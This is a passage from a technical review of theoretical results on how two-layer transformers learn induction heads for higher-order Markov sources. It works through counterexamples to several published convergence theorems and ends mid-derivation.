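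The gradient of a transformer can make the same mistake. Take a two-layer model that predicts from a blank token, and suppose that its second layer adds up the matches from all heads with a tiny scale β₀. For two equally common symbols and a long sequence, the first-order improvement in the loss from one head is

(β₀/2) × (Σ a_d ρ_d)²,

where the sum runs over the offsets d, a_d is the head's attention at offset d, and ρ_d is the correlation between bits d places apart. For the XOR source, the correlation is 0 at offsets 1 and 2 and 0.64 at offset 3. Starting from equal attention, every head would therefore move toward offset 3. The true pair of parents affects the loss only through terms of order β₀², where the matches at two offsets multiply each other. With β₀ as small as in the one-parent theorem, these terms are negligible in the first stage.

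Such a source is an extreme case and does not conflict with the successful experiments of Nichani and colleagues. Their kernels had random Dirichlet rows, for which the signals of both parents cancel exactly with probability zero. But a theorem about several parents still has to deal with such a source. Cheng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the parents, each taken alone, have different average effects. In the XOR source the two effects are the same, since each parent alone gives probability 1/2 to both bits. *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses a higher-order argument in which the scores fall steadily with distance, whereas in the XOR source the score is zero at the parents and rises at offset 3. Chen and colleagues score whole sets of offsets instead of single ones, with a penalty for larger sets.

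## Proofs that gradient training finds several parents

The one-parent theorem is hard to extend to several parents because heads that start identical stay identical during training, and because a parent may carry no signal on its own. Chen and colleagues avoid the first problem by starting each head close to its final state, which is a much stronger assumption than their description suggests. They deal with the second by training a feedforward layer that compares whole sets of offsets.

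### A head for every offset and a coefficient for every set

The source has a fixed parent set but uses a new kernel for each sequence. The transformer uses a window of the previous M positions, which must extend past the most distant parent. Its first layer has one head for each offset in the window, and attention in this layer depends only on distance. One head per offset is enough because a blank token occupies the next token's position.

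For each set A of at most D heads, the feedforward layer has one trainable coefficient c_A. It outputs every product of one entry from the output of each head in A, scaled by c_A. The full output vector has 37 entries with three heads, three symbols and sets of at most two heads, and 6,561 entries with eight heads, two symbols and sets of any size.

Inner products of these vectors are much simpler. If each head copies a single token, the inner product for two positions is the sum of c_A² over all sets A on which their histories agree completely. The model then divides every vector by the square root of the sum of all the c_A². This is a simplified form of layer normalization, and it gives exactly unit length when each head copies a single token. The second attention layer has one head and one trainable number, the scale β. The score of an earlier position becomes

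score = β × (sum of p_A over the sets A on which its history matches the end of the sequence),

where p_A is c_A² divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients.

Training should bring one share p_A close to 1 and make β large. The model then averages the tokens that followed an exact match on the offsets in A. Chen and colleagues call this a generalized induction head, because A need not be the parent set. Unlike the design with k copying heads, it gives partial matches no more weight than complete mismatches. In the usual example sequence, 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, the last three tokens have not occurred together in that order before. The k-head design predicted a 0 with near certainty from two partial matches. A generalized induction head with offsets 1, 2 and 3 instead uses the overall frequencies from position 4 on, which give 0 a probability of 3/5.

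### The three stages

The convergence result, Theorem 3.6, concerns gradient flow on the population loss. Each stage trains one group of parameters while the others stay frozen:

| Stage | Parameters trained | What happens | Time needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set coefficients c_A | The best set's share approaches 1 exponentially fast | log T / (β₀ × gap) |
| 2 | Positional parameters of the first layer | Each head in that set concentrates on its own offset, with an error that shrinks like 1/time | T / (β₀ × gap) |
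| 3 | Scale β | β grows quickly at first, then slowly, up to (log T)/8 | not stated |

The gap is the difference between the scores of the best and second-best sets, under a measure defined below. The initial scale β₀ must be at most of order T^(−3/2), so the first stage takes at least about T^1.5 log T and the second at least about T^2.5.

At the end of the third stage, a matching position has only T^(1/8) times the weight of a non-matching one, or about 5.6 times for a sequence of a million tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model differs from an exact generalized induction head by at most a constant times T^(−1/8). Halving this bound requires sequences 256 times as long, which is still far better than the guarantee for one parent.

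According to the theorem, β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β late in the third stage, which would make it grow like the square root of time. The paper's discussion instead describes the growth as logarithmic, and a short calculation supports this. For large β, the prediction error is proportional to e^(−β), so the excess loss and its slope with respect to β are both proportional to e^(−2β). Under gradient flow, β then grows like half the logarithm of time.

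The theorem also requires very long sequences, because its condition for the third stage contains high powers of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest transition probability. For the noisy XOR source with flip rate 0.1, the sequence length T would have to be large enough for T/(log T)⁴ to exceed about 10²⁴, up to an unspecified constant. The experiments used sequences of 100 tokens, so the theorem explains the direction of training much better than it predicts the sequence length needed.

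### How training scores a set of offsets

The reasoning follows the one-parent argument: β is still tiny, and raising c_A shifts a little weight toward the positions whose histories match on A. Chen and colleagues show that log c_A² grows at a rate proportional to

score(A) = Σ μ(u)² × (Σ π(s | u)² / μ(s) − 1),

minus a term that is the same for all sets. The outer sum runs over the possible combinations u of tokens at the offsets in A, and the inner sum over the possible next tokens s. Here μ(u) and μ(s) are long-run frequencies, π(s | u) is the probability that s follows u, and the whole expression is averaged over kernels. Because the common term cancels when two sets are compared, the set with the highest score pulls ahead of every other set exponentially fast.

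Ordinary chi-squared mutual information would contain μ(u) only once. The extra factor appears because a context contributes only if it occurs twice, once at the end of the sequence and once earlier. Larger sets have rarer contexts, so the factor acts as a penalty on size. It comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy itself, and nobody has to add it to the loss. If all combinations of tokens at the offsets in A are equally common, the score is

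score(A) = (chi-squared information of A) / S^|A|,

where |A| is the number of offsets in A. With two symbols, an additional offset has to more than double the information to be worth including.

For every source, adding offsets to the true parent set lowers the score, because the extra tokens add no information and make the contexts rarer. The chosen set therefore never contains all the parents plus other offsets.

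### A cleaner source can lead to the wrong set

The noisy XOR source shows both the strength and the weakness of this score. Scores for single offsets miss its parents, but a set score can find them, because the pair {1, 2} has its own coefficient from the start. The following scores are worked out by hand from the formula, for a window of three:

| Set of offsets | {1} or {2} | {3} | {1, 2} (parents) | {1, 3} or {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
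|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, flip rate 0.1 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 0.410 | 0.640 |
| Score, flip rate 0.1 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Score, flip rate 0.2 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.061 |

At flip rate 0.2, the parents have the highest score, so training selects them, which is an advance over the one-parent argument. At flip rate 0.1, offset 3 has the highest score although it is not a parent. It provides less information than the two parents together, but it has two possible contexts instead of four.

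With d = 1 − 2 × (flip rate), the parents score d²/4 and offset 3 scores d⁴/2. Offset 3 therefore scores higher when the flip rate is below about 0.146, so a cleaner source leads to the wrong set. As the noise disappears, offset 3 becomes almost as informative as the parents, while the penalty still favours it by a factor of two.

Chen and colleagues defend selecting smaller sets as a compromise, because a large context may occur too rarely in a short sequence to give a good estimate. But the score does not include the sequence length, so a staged run at flip rate 0.1 settles on offset 3 however long the sequences are. The coefficients are frozen after the first stage, so later training cannot correct the mistake. The best possible cross-entropy from offset 3 is 0.47, compared with 0.33 from the true parents. Theorem 3.6 therefore proves convergence to a particular predictor, which may be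 clearly worse than the best one. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues instead compares the loss directly with that of a predictor that is given the kernel.

### When the chosen set is the parent set

Section 3.4 of the paper gives two conditions under which the method selects exactly the parents. Both assume that every window as long as the largest parent offset is uniformly distributed in the long run. The first condition is that each token has one parent. The second is that the number of parents n is known in advance and the feedforward layer contains only sets of exactly n offsets. The penalty is then the same for every set, so the method selects the set with the most information, which is the set of parents.

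The argument relies on a claim that windows of every other length are then uniform as well, which is false for any source with dependence. In the XOR source, all pairs of neighbouring bits are equally common, but at a flip rate of 0.1, triples that obey the XOR rule are nine times as common as triples that break it. If triples were uniform too, the third bit would be independent of the first two.

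The one-parent condition still holds despite this error. If all S symbols are equally common, no combination of tokens at one or more offsets has a frequency above 1/S. The score of any set is therefore at most its information divided by S, and the parent reaches the maximum.

The condition with a known number of parents fails for the XOR source with flip rate 0.05 and a window of six. When only pairs of offsets are allowed, the parents {1, 2} score 0.2025, but the pair {3, 6} scores 0.272, even though offset 6 adds no information once offset 3 is known. The bits three and six places back usually agree, so two of their four combinations are common, and common contexts receive a smaller penalty. The condition does work if the combinations of tokens are equally common for every candidate set.

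Chen and colleagues also conclude that the chosen set never has more offsets than there are parents. Their proof uses the same uniform formula, so it needs the same stronger assumption.

### How much the starting point assumes

The theorem requires head h to start with its largest positional parameter at offset h. Condition (3.8) sets the minimum lead over all its other parameters:

lead ≥ log(M − 1) − log((1 + g/14)^(1/(2H)) − 1),

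where H is the number of heads and g is the gap divided by the best score. Putting this lead through the softmax gives a simpler form. Each head must start with at least

(1 + g/14)^(−1/(2H))

of its attention on its own offset. The window size M has cancelled. Since g cannot exceed 1, the requirement is strict for every source:

| Heads and window size | Relative gap g | Required lead | Starting attention on own offset |
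|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (largest possible) | 5.2 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 0.22 (XOR, flip rate 0.1) | 6.7 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 99.8% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 99.97% |

Chen and colleagues describe the condition as "slightly breaking the symmetry" between heads. A lead of 5.8 gives the assigned offset about 340 times the weight of any other offset. With small random initial values, each of the three offsets would get about a third of the attention. The theorem therefore starts from a first layer that already copies the whole window almost perfectly.

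The proof needs this because it treats each head's output as a copy of one token. Attention on other offsets makes the matches less exact, which could hide the difference between the best set and the second-best. The proof multiplies the squared attention shares of all H heads. Ignoring smaller errors, its bound on the growth of the best set is positive only if this product exceeds 2/(2 + g). With three heads and g = 0.5, this requires a share of about 96.3 per cent per head. Better constants would therefore relax the condition only a little.

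The growth with the number of heads is easier to avoid, because a set contains at most D heads and the product therefore has to cover only D heads instead of all H. With 64 heads, sets of at most two heads and g = 0.5, a starting share of 99.1 per cent would then be enough.

In the second stage, training closes the small remaining gap between the product of squared shares and 1. With three heads, g = 0.5 and two offsets in the chosen set, this gap starts at about 2.3 per cent. The argument resembles the one for a single parent. If head h belongs to the best set, the gain from attending to offset h is proportional to twice the set's score. For another offset i, the gain is at most the set's score plus the score of the set with h replaced by i. Since the replacement set scores lower, head h keeps shifting its attention toward offset h.

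The starting point gives every offset in the window its own head, so it does not reveal which offsets are parents. Training learns which set of offsets to use in the first stage and sharpens the match in the third. But the theorem assumes that different heads already handle different offsets, and getting them to do so was the original obstacle with several parents. The model must also be large. A window of 64 needs 64 heads even if there are only two parents, and the feedforward layer needs 2,081 coefficients to cover all sets of up to two offsets.

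Cheng and colleagues make a related criticism, saying that learning in this model happens only in the feedforward layer and bypasses attention. They are right that the feedforward layer selects the parents, but the second stage does train the attention parameters.

### Experiments with weaker starting points

Chen and colleagues show experimentally that condition (3.8) is sufficient but not necessary. They trained a model with three heads, a window of three and sets of at most two offsets on data with three symbols and parents at offsets 1 and 2. They used 9,000 of 10,000 random kernels for training. The kernel rows came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, so most contexts had one nearly certain continuation. The first-layer parameters started at 3 for each head's own offset and 0.01 for the others, a lead of 2.99 that puts about 91 per cent of the attention on the assigned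 offset.

Training in three separate stages went as the theorem describes. The share of the set {1, 2} rose to nearly 1 early in the first stage. In the second stage, the heads for offsets 1 and 2 became sharper, while the head for offset 3 hardly changed because the feedforward layer did not use its output. In the third stage, the scale β rose quickly and then levelled off. The three stages took 2,000, 50,000 and 5,000 passes over the data.

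A second experiment trained all the parameters at once and added query, key and value matrices to the first layer. The initial lead was only 0.99, which put about 57 per cent of the attention on the assigned offset. The wrong set, {2, 3}, dominated at first, but {1, 2} overtook it after further training, and the loss fell sharply. The final share of {1, 2} was about 0.6, with two other sets at about 0.2 each, so the selection was less complete than in the staged run. The query and key matrices stayed close to zero, and the value matrix became proportional to the identity, which supports leaving all three out of the theoretical model.

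This recovery matters for the XOR source because an early mistake may not be permanent if the coefficients keep changing while β grows. However, the theorem does not cover joint training, and one successful run on a different source does not show that joint training would correct the choice of offset 3. Chen and colleagues argue that the three stages should appear by themselves because they run at exponential, polynomial and logarithmic speeds, but the early lead of {2, 3} shows that the stages were not fully separated in practice.

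The joint run also partly tested normalization. It divided each head's output by its length before the feedforward layer, but it kept the simplified normalization for the polynomial features after that layer and never subtracted a mean. The result therefore supports using true unit length at one point in the model, but it does not test standard layer normalization throughout.

Chen and colleagues found that the model from the staged run also worked on sequences of 10 to 1,000 tokens with less predictable kernels than in training. Its loss generally fell as the sequences got longer, as expected of a model that counts matches, although it rose slightly just beyond the training length for the least predictable kernels.

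In both training runs, each head initially favored a different offset. The experiments show that this preference can be much weaker than the theorem requires, but they do not test random initialization.

### A separate target for each head

Cheng and colleagues allow the parents to lie anywhere earlier in the sequence. Each position has either no parents or exactly K of them, and the graph is the same for every sequence. The model is a single attention layer with K heads. Each head has a table of scores for pairs of positions, as in the one-parent theorem. The model outputs its attention pattern, so it identifies parents but does not predict the next token.

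All the tables start at zero, but the heads can still learn different parents because each has its own objective. Head ℓ is trained to find the ℓ-th parent, counting from the earliest. A marginal kernel guides its training by giving the probability of each child token given only the ℓ-th parent, with the other parents averaged out. The marginal kernels must differ from parent to parent.

For a pair of positions, kernel-guided mutual information in its main version is

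average of log(P(child token, earlier token) / (P(child token) P(earlier token))).

The probabilities inside the logarithm are those of the pair being scored, but the average is taken over the distribution expected for the ℓ-th parent and its child. If all positions have the same token frequencies, a pair's score falls short of the maximum by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the expected distribution and the actual one. The score is therefore highest for the pair whose statistics best match the head's assigned kernel. The pair with the most information no longer automatically scores highest, which prevents the heads from collapsing onto the same parent.

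The full objective adds up each head's scores, weighted by its attention. Because no term contains two heads, training amounts to K independent one-parent problems, each with the same form of gradient as before. Cheng and colleagues prove that each head's attention approaches 1 on its highest-scoring position. Up to a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy ε, the number of steps is at most of order

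(KT/ε + KT² log T) / (learning rate × gap),

where the gap is now the smallest difference between a head's best and second-best positions. In their experiments, the number of steps did grow in proportion to T² log T and to 1/gap.

### Where the marginal kernels come from

An ordinary sequence does not indicate which parent belongs to which head, so Cheng and colleagues propose appending K random tokens to each sequence, followed by one token that the kernel generates from them. The position of each random token identifies which parent it represents. Many such examples provide an estimate of each marginal kernel. The method thus gives each head a statistical description of its parent, rather than the offset that the initialization of Chen and colleagues assigns.

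The estimate does not quite match the definition, because the appended parents are independent and uniformly distributed, while the definition averages over the parents' stationary distribution, in which they may be strongly correlated. For example, suppose there are two symbols, and a child equals its later parent with probability 0.9 if its parents agree and 0.8 if they disagree. The child then agrees with its earlier parent 82 per cent of the time in an ordinary second-order chain, but only 55 per cent of the time in the appended examples. The proof that the estimate is accurate treats these two quantities as equal.

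The two main guarantees also apply to different versions of the score. The estimation procedure is for the version based on the chi-squared divergence, while the theorem on recovering the parents is for the version with the logarithm. In the example just given, the chi-squared version fails even with exact kernels. With two equally common symbols, its score is the correlation in the head's assigned kernel times the correlation between the two positions. Both assigned correlations are positive, so both heads still collapse onto the position with the strongest correlation.

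### The recovery theorem fails on some graphs

Theorem IV.3 states that, with the logarithmic score, each head's best position is its assigned parent. The proof assumes that the same marginal kernel describes the ℓ-th parent everywhere in the graph. Cheng and colleagues verify the required facts for a chain of order K. Their claim that the extension to general graphs follows is wrong, because the correlation between two parents depends on where they are in the graph.

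A graph of four positions is enough to show the problem. Use the two-symbol kernel above, let positions 1 and 2 have no parents, give position 3 the parents 1 and 2, and give position 4 the parents 1 and 3. In a second-order chain, a token agrees with its earlier parent 82.2 per cent of the time and with its later parent 88.9 per cent of the time. These are the targets for the two heads. For position 4, the scores work out as follows:

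| Candidate position | 1 (earlier parent) | 2 (not a parent) | 3 (later parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with position 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 88.2% |
| Score for the first head | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Score for the second head | 0.301 | 0.322 | 0.344 |

The second head selects position 3, but the first head selects position 2, which is not a parent. Positions 1 and 3 agree less often than neighbouring tokens in a chain, which weakens the link between positions 1 and 4. Position 2 matches the expected kernel better than position 1 does. The kernel is positive and its marginal kernels differ, so this graph satisfies the stated assumptions.

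The convergence result still holds, since each head settles on its highest-scoring position. Training also recovers the parents for chains of order K, where every set of parents has the same joint distribution. For general graphs, the theorem must either assume that property or use a separate marginal kernel for each position.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless found that the attention patterns matched the true graph with both versions of the score, in experiments with ten positions, three symbols, two parents per position and one fixed kernel. For the logarithmic version, however, they supplied the exact population values instead of estimating them from sequences. When some positions had only one parent, the spare head either duplicated the other head or spread its attention over unrelated positions.

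They also compared their method with five classical graph-learning algorithms on five datasets of 10,000 samples each. Their method and two of the classical algorithms recovered every edge. Their method took 0.06 seconds, while those two took about 1.1 seconds. The comparison is uneven because the kernel-guided score uses marginal kernels that the classical algorithms do not receive.

### Later work on several offsets

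*What One Cannot, Two Can* gives a convergence result for order k in its appendix, but it assumes that one of the two first-layer heads is already optimal and trains only the other. D'Angelo and colleagues give each offset its own matching strength in the second layer, so a match at one offset can count more than a match at another. They provide a construction and trained models, but no proof of convergence.

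*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) drops the assumption that each head has its own offset. It studies a source that chooses one of m offsets at random for each new token, then generates the token by applying a fixed first-order kernel to the token at that offset. Each sequence has its own probabilities for the offsets, called mixture weights, which the transformer must infer. With two symbols and eight offsets, this source has 9 free parameters, compared with 256 for a general eighth-order kernel. It has fewer parameters because it adds up the offsets' contributions, but this also prevents it from expressing XOR.

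D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer for this task with one head per layer. The first layer uses the known kernel to estimate which offset produced each token. Suppose there are two offsets and the kernel repeats a symbol with probability 0.8. If a token equals the one before it but differs from the one two places back, offset 1 gets a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Position-dependent values store each offset's probability in a separate vector entry, so one head can handle all the offsets. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence. The third layer turns the averages into attention weights on the last m tokens and applies the kernel to those tokens.

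This design computes one step of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to probabilities, starting from equal mixture weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that this step gives a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal prediction. They also trained transformers from random initial weights and found attention patterns and predictions similar to the design's. Deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. The theorem covers only the existence of the weights, so the evidence that training finds the design is experimental.

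Other recent theory, such as that of Sagitova and colleagues, studies how heads become different without an assigned target, but on tasks other than Markov prediction. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies how many training samples it takes for distinct heads to emerge on a task much like theirs. Chen and colleagues avoid that question by using the population loss.

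## Training part of the two-layer model

The smallest design that handles every order has two layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can*, which proves that its weights exist, also contains three theorems about training. Theorem 4 covers first-order chains. Theorems 9 and 10, in the appendix, cover order 2 and general order k, but for the larger model with two heads in the first layer. All three train only a few numbers and fix the rest by hand:

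| | Theorem 4 | Theorems 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 2 and general k |
| First layer | one head, trained | one trained head and one already optimal head |
| Trained numbers | a positional score for each distance, then the second layer's scale | a positional score for each distance |
| Attention to the current token | allowed | switched off from the start |
| Second layer's scale | starts tiny, then grows by training | starts tiny, then set to infinity by hand |
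| Update rule | gradient descent | gradient descent with a preconditioner that depends on k |

### First-order chains

In the first stage of Theorem 4, gradient descent changes the positional scores. They all start at zero, so at first the head attends equally to every token up to that point. In the second stage these scores stay fixed and training changes only the scale β of the second attention layer. All other weights keep their ideal values throughout.

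The conditions on the kernels are those of the one-parent theorem, with every transition probability above γ/S. If the sequence length T exceeds some polynomial in S and 1/γ, there are learning rates and training times for which

loss − L* ≤ C log(T + 1) / (T + 1)^(cγ),

where L* is again the loss of a predictor that knows the kernel, and c does not depend on γ or S.

This is close to a special case of the theorem by Nichani and colleagues. Their first layer has a score for every pair of positions, about half a million for a sequence of 1,000 tokens, whereas this model has one score per distance, or about a thousand. The gradient for a distance is the sum of the gradients at all positions. The previous token has the strongest signal at every position, so it also has the strongest signal in the sum.

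For the second stage, *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses the lemmas of Nichani and colleagues without new proofs, because after the first stage its model is essentially the same as theirs. The paper concludes in its appendix that β grows without limit. This is plausible, but the lemmas cover its growth only up to a bound.

The single-head design depends on the feedforward layer removing the oldest token from the history vector. Theorem 4 does not cover this step, because at order 1 the last layer needs only the current token, which the residual connection already supplies.

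The theorem assumes that the feedforward layer gives the right output even while the first layer is untrained. This assumption causes no problem at order 1, but it cannot hold at order 2, where the output must include the previous token. If the untrained head averages a long sequence with equally many 0s and 1s, it outputs about (0.5, 0.5), whatever the previous token was. With the weights from the existence proof, the feedforward layer then produces about (−0.09, 0.16) if the current token is 1 and (0.16, −0.09) if it is 0. Neither vector depends on the previous token, and no other feedforward layer could recover that token from the same input.

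### Why offset 1 wins under plain gradient descent

For higher orders, *What One Cannot, Two Can* avoids this difficulty by adding a second first-layer head. One head already averages the last k tokens, including the current one, with equal weights. Training only has to make the other head collect the k tokens before the current one.

Because the second layer's scale starts out tiny, attention again moves toward the distances with above-average scores. Take the two-symbol kernel used earlier, in which a token equals its later parent with probability 0.9 if its two parents agree and 0.8 if they disagree. For this kernel, the score of an offset is proportional to the correlation between tokens that far apart:

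| Offset | 0 (current token) | 1 (parent) | 2 (parent) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The prior in the first-order theorem prevents the current token from having the highest score. The higher-order theorems assume sources that tend to repeat symbols, so the current token has the highest score, and their proof has to switch off attention to it by setting its positional score to minus infinity.

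Offset 1 then has the highest score, and its lead reinforces itself, as in the one-parent theorem. Plain gradient descent would eventually put nearly all the attention on offset 1, even though offset 2 is also a parent.

### A preconditioner that is told the order

A preconditioner rescales each component of the gradient before the update. In Theorems 9 and 10, it multiplies the update for each offset j from 2 to k by

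(update for offset 1) / (update for offset j).

The result is the update for offset 1, so all offsets from 1 to k receive the same update. If offset 1 has a higher score than every offset beyond k, each offset from 1 to k ends up with a share of 1/k.

The order k is thus an input to the training procedure and is not learned from the data. If k were set to 3 for the second-order source above, the first three offsets would each get a third of the attention, although offset 3 is not a parent. The scores of offsets 2 to k don't affect how the attention is divided among the chosen offsets.

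Following the loss gradient also does not lead to equal weights. When offsets 1 and 2 share nearly all the attention, the average score is close to 0.71 in the units of the table. Offset 2 scores below that, at 0.64, so its own gradient would lower its attention. By then the preconditioner's factor is negative and reverses that step. Earlier in training, the gradient for offset 2 passes through zero, where the factor is undefined.

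Practical optimizers also rescale gradients, but they compute the scaling from the gradients, without information about which offsets are parents. Theorems 9 and 10 therefore provide little evidence about how such optimizers would behave.

### Equal weights lose the order of the tokens

According to Theorem 9, the trained head splits its attention equally between offsets 1 and 2, and the model becomes the conditional 2-gram once the second layer is made infinitely sharp. Theorem 10 is the corresponding claim for order k, with each offset receiving 1/k of the attention.

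But with equal weights, the histories 0 1 and 1 0 both average to (0.5, 0.5). The head fixed in advance also weights its tokens equally, so it has the same problem. Layer normalization and a sharper softmax cannot separate identical vectors, so the model counts what followed either history.

On a long sequence from the example kernel, the two ways of counting approach these probabilities for a 1:

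| Last two tokens | 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional 2-gram (correct) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The pairs 0 1 and 1 0 are equally common, because after switching from 0 to 1 the sequence must switch back before it can do so again. Merging them gives the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5, and a longer sequence does not help.

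The mistake more than cancels the benefit of looking at a second token. The model with equal weights reaches a cross-entropy of 0.366 on this source, which is worse than the 0.349 of an ordinary first-order induction head that ignores the earlier parent. The conditional 2-gram approaches 0.345.

The problem gets worse at higher orders. With two symbols and order 8, equal weights reduce the 256 histories to nine vectors, one for each number of 1s.

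The proof of the last step refers to the two-head existence proof, but that proof depends on weights that triple with each step back. At order 2, any unequal split between the two tokens would preserve their order, provided both heads used the same split. The preconditioner forces the weights to be equal, which removes the order information that the second layer needs.

### What the conditions on the source allow

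Theorem 9 applies to two symbols and places three conditions on the kernel:

- A symbol is more likely after two copies of itself than after one copy followed by the other symbol.
- Starting from two copies of a symbol, the probability of seeing that symbol two steps later, added up over both symbols, is at least 1.
- The source is "time reversible".

The example kernel satisfies the first two. The third is harder to assess because the printed formula does not match its name. If P(a, b, c) is the frequency of the consecutive tokens a, b, c, time reversibility would require P(a, b, c) = P(c, b, a), but the formula requires P(a, b, c) = P(b, c, a), which rotates the tokens.

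With two symbols, the rotation condition makes 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 0 equally common, and likewise 0 1 1, 1 0 1 and 1 1 0, so the next token has the same distribution after 0 1 as after 1 0. The model's prediction therefore approaches the correct probability on long sequences, even though the model merges the two histories. On a finite sequence, the prediction still differs from the conditional 2-gram because it combines the counts for the two pairs.

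Under this reading, Theorem 9 covers only sources in which the order of the parents does not matter. Offsets 1 and 2 also have the same score, so the proof's claim that offset 1 scores higher is false, and the preconditioner has almost nothing to correct.

If the condition means what its name suggests, it excludes no stationary second-order source with two symbols, because every such source has the same statistics forwards and backwards. Under that reading, the example kernel satisfies all three conditions, and the claim about the conditional 2-gram is false.

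Even the claim about equal attention can fail under that second reading. In one example, the two parents swap roles, so a token equals its *earlier* parent with probability 0.9 if the parents agree and 0.8 if they disagree. The three conditions still hold, but the correlations at offsets 1 to 4 are now 0.33, 0.73, 0.31 and 0.54. Offsets 1 and 2 both receive the update for offset 1, which is smaller than the update for offset 4, so attention moves to offset 4, which is not a parent.

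Theorem 10 has a more basic problem. It treats the last k tokens as the state of a first-order chain and requires that chain to satisfy detailed balance, meaning every move between two states is as common as the reverse move. The proof uses detailed balance to write the score of an offset as a sum of terms that shrink with distance. The theorem also assumes that all the eigenvalues of the transition matrix are positive and that each term has a positive coefficient, which makes the scores fall steadily from offset 1 on.

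Theorem 10 requires detailed balance, which no random source of order 2 or higher can satisfy. For example, appending a 1 to the state 0 0 gives the state 0 1. A single step cannot turn 0 1 back into 0 0, because the 1 is still among the last two tokens after that step. A move can be reversed only if the new token equals the one two places back, so a source that satisfied detailed balance would always repeat that token and would not be random. As stated, the theorem applies to no real higher-order source, because it also requires the chain to be irreducible and aperiodic, which rules out even these repeating sources unless there is only one symbol.

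A weaker theorem could probably avoid this by assuming directly that offset 1 has a higher score than every offset beyond k. The preconditioned updates would then lead to equal weights, as they do for the first example kernel. But the result would still not be the conditional k-gram unless the kernel ignored the order of the parents.

### The single-head model above order one

*What One Cannot, Two Can* claims in its abstract to analyze learning only for a simplified first-order model, and its conclusion leaves the learning dynamics of higher-order processes to future research. The appendix describes the two-head analysis as a first step that needs strong assumptions about the initialization, the training procedure and the data.

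Nobody has proved convergence above order 1 for the two-layer model with one head per layer. Theorems 9 and 10 concern a different model, so they would not settle the question even if their conclusions were correct. A proof for the single-head model would have to show that the first layer learns unequal weights while the feedforward layer learns to decode them. Each depends on the other, and the available theorems avoid this difficulty by fixing one of the two layers in advance.

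Work from 2026 does not seem to have closed this gap. D'Angelo and Flammarion cite the analysis by Chen and colleagues as the extension of the first-order training result to higher orders. But the model in that analysis has a separate head for each offset, so it never has to pack several tokens into one vector. The model of D'Angelo and colleagues also has a separate head for each offset, and it has no convergence proof.

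## Learning in stages and the division of labour between heads

The proofs for several parents either give each head its own offset or target before training, or freeze part of the model. In ordinary training, the heads start almost alike and all the weights change at once. Yüksel and colleagues study how such heads come to attend to different positions. They use their fixed-kernel source, in which each group of past positions contributes through its own matrix.

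If z_g is the weighted average of the one-hot token vectors in group g, the next token has the distribution

softmax(A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + A_H z_H),

where H is the number of groups. A larger matrix gives its group more influence, and the numbering runs from the strongest group to the weakest. In the solution with one head per group, head g attends to the positions in group g, and its value matrix is A_g.

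Other solutions produce the same sum. For example, with parents at offsets 1 and 2, one head could split its attention between them 2/3 to 1/3 and the other 1/3 to 2/3, with value matrices 2A₁ − A₂ and 2A₂ − A₁ respectively. Training still converged to one group per head whenever the groups did not overlap.

### All heads on one group, then one head at a time

In the main experiment, the source has order 12 and 50 distinct tokens. The three groups cover offsets 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12, and their matrices are random orthogonal matrices multiplied by 28.9, 17 and 10. Yüksel and colleagues trained a standard one-layer transformer with three heads on 9,000 sequences:

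| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | evenly over all positions |
| 60 | all three on the strongest group, with a little attention on the second |
| 300 | two on the strongest group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | one head on each group |

In the early phase, which they call competitive, all heads learn the same pattern. The heads separate in the later phase, which they call cooperative. The model's predictions go through the same stages. They first come close to those of a predictor that uses only the strongest group, then to those of one that uses the two strongest, and finally to the true probabilities. At each stage, the model therefore learns where a group is at about the same time as it learns what the group's matrix does.

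The model learns the groups in order of strength, not distance. When the strongest group was the farthest away, the model still learned it first, and the stages were even easier to see. The stages also appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, with two layers, and with fresh data at every step.

For further tests, Yüksel and colleagues removed everything the task does not need from the model, including layer normalization, the feedforward layer and the residual connections. They initialized the value matrices to zero and drew the initial attention scores at random between −u and u. A smaller u made learning slower. When u = 0, the heads were exactly symmetric and the model never progressed beyond the first group.

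The ratio between the strengths of successive groups also affects how the loss falls. At a ratio of 1.5 the loss fell in three distinct steps, while at 1.3 the steps overlapped. With equal strengths there were only two steps, because the model learned one group first and then the other two together.

With fewer training sequences, the model completed fewer stages before its validation loss stopped improving. When trained on 600 sequences, it attended mainly to the two strongest groups even after it had begun to fit noise. Stopping early thus gave a simpler predictor with a shorter effective context, which can help when data are scarce. The stages also appeared with unlimited data, so limited data cannot cause them.

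### From attention to tensor factorization

The theory replaces this task with a simpler one. Each group is a single position, the inputs at different positions are independent random vectors, and the model predicts a vector instead of a token. The target is the sum of Aᵢxᵢ over the positions i, plus noise, and Aᵢ is zero at positions that do not affect the target. Head h has a value matrix V_h and gives position i the attention weight s_h(i), which depends only on the position.

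If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance in every direction, the cross terms in the squared error average to zero. What remains is

loss = ½ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Σ_h s_h(i) V_h‖² + a constant,

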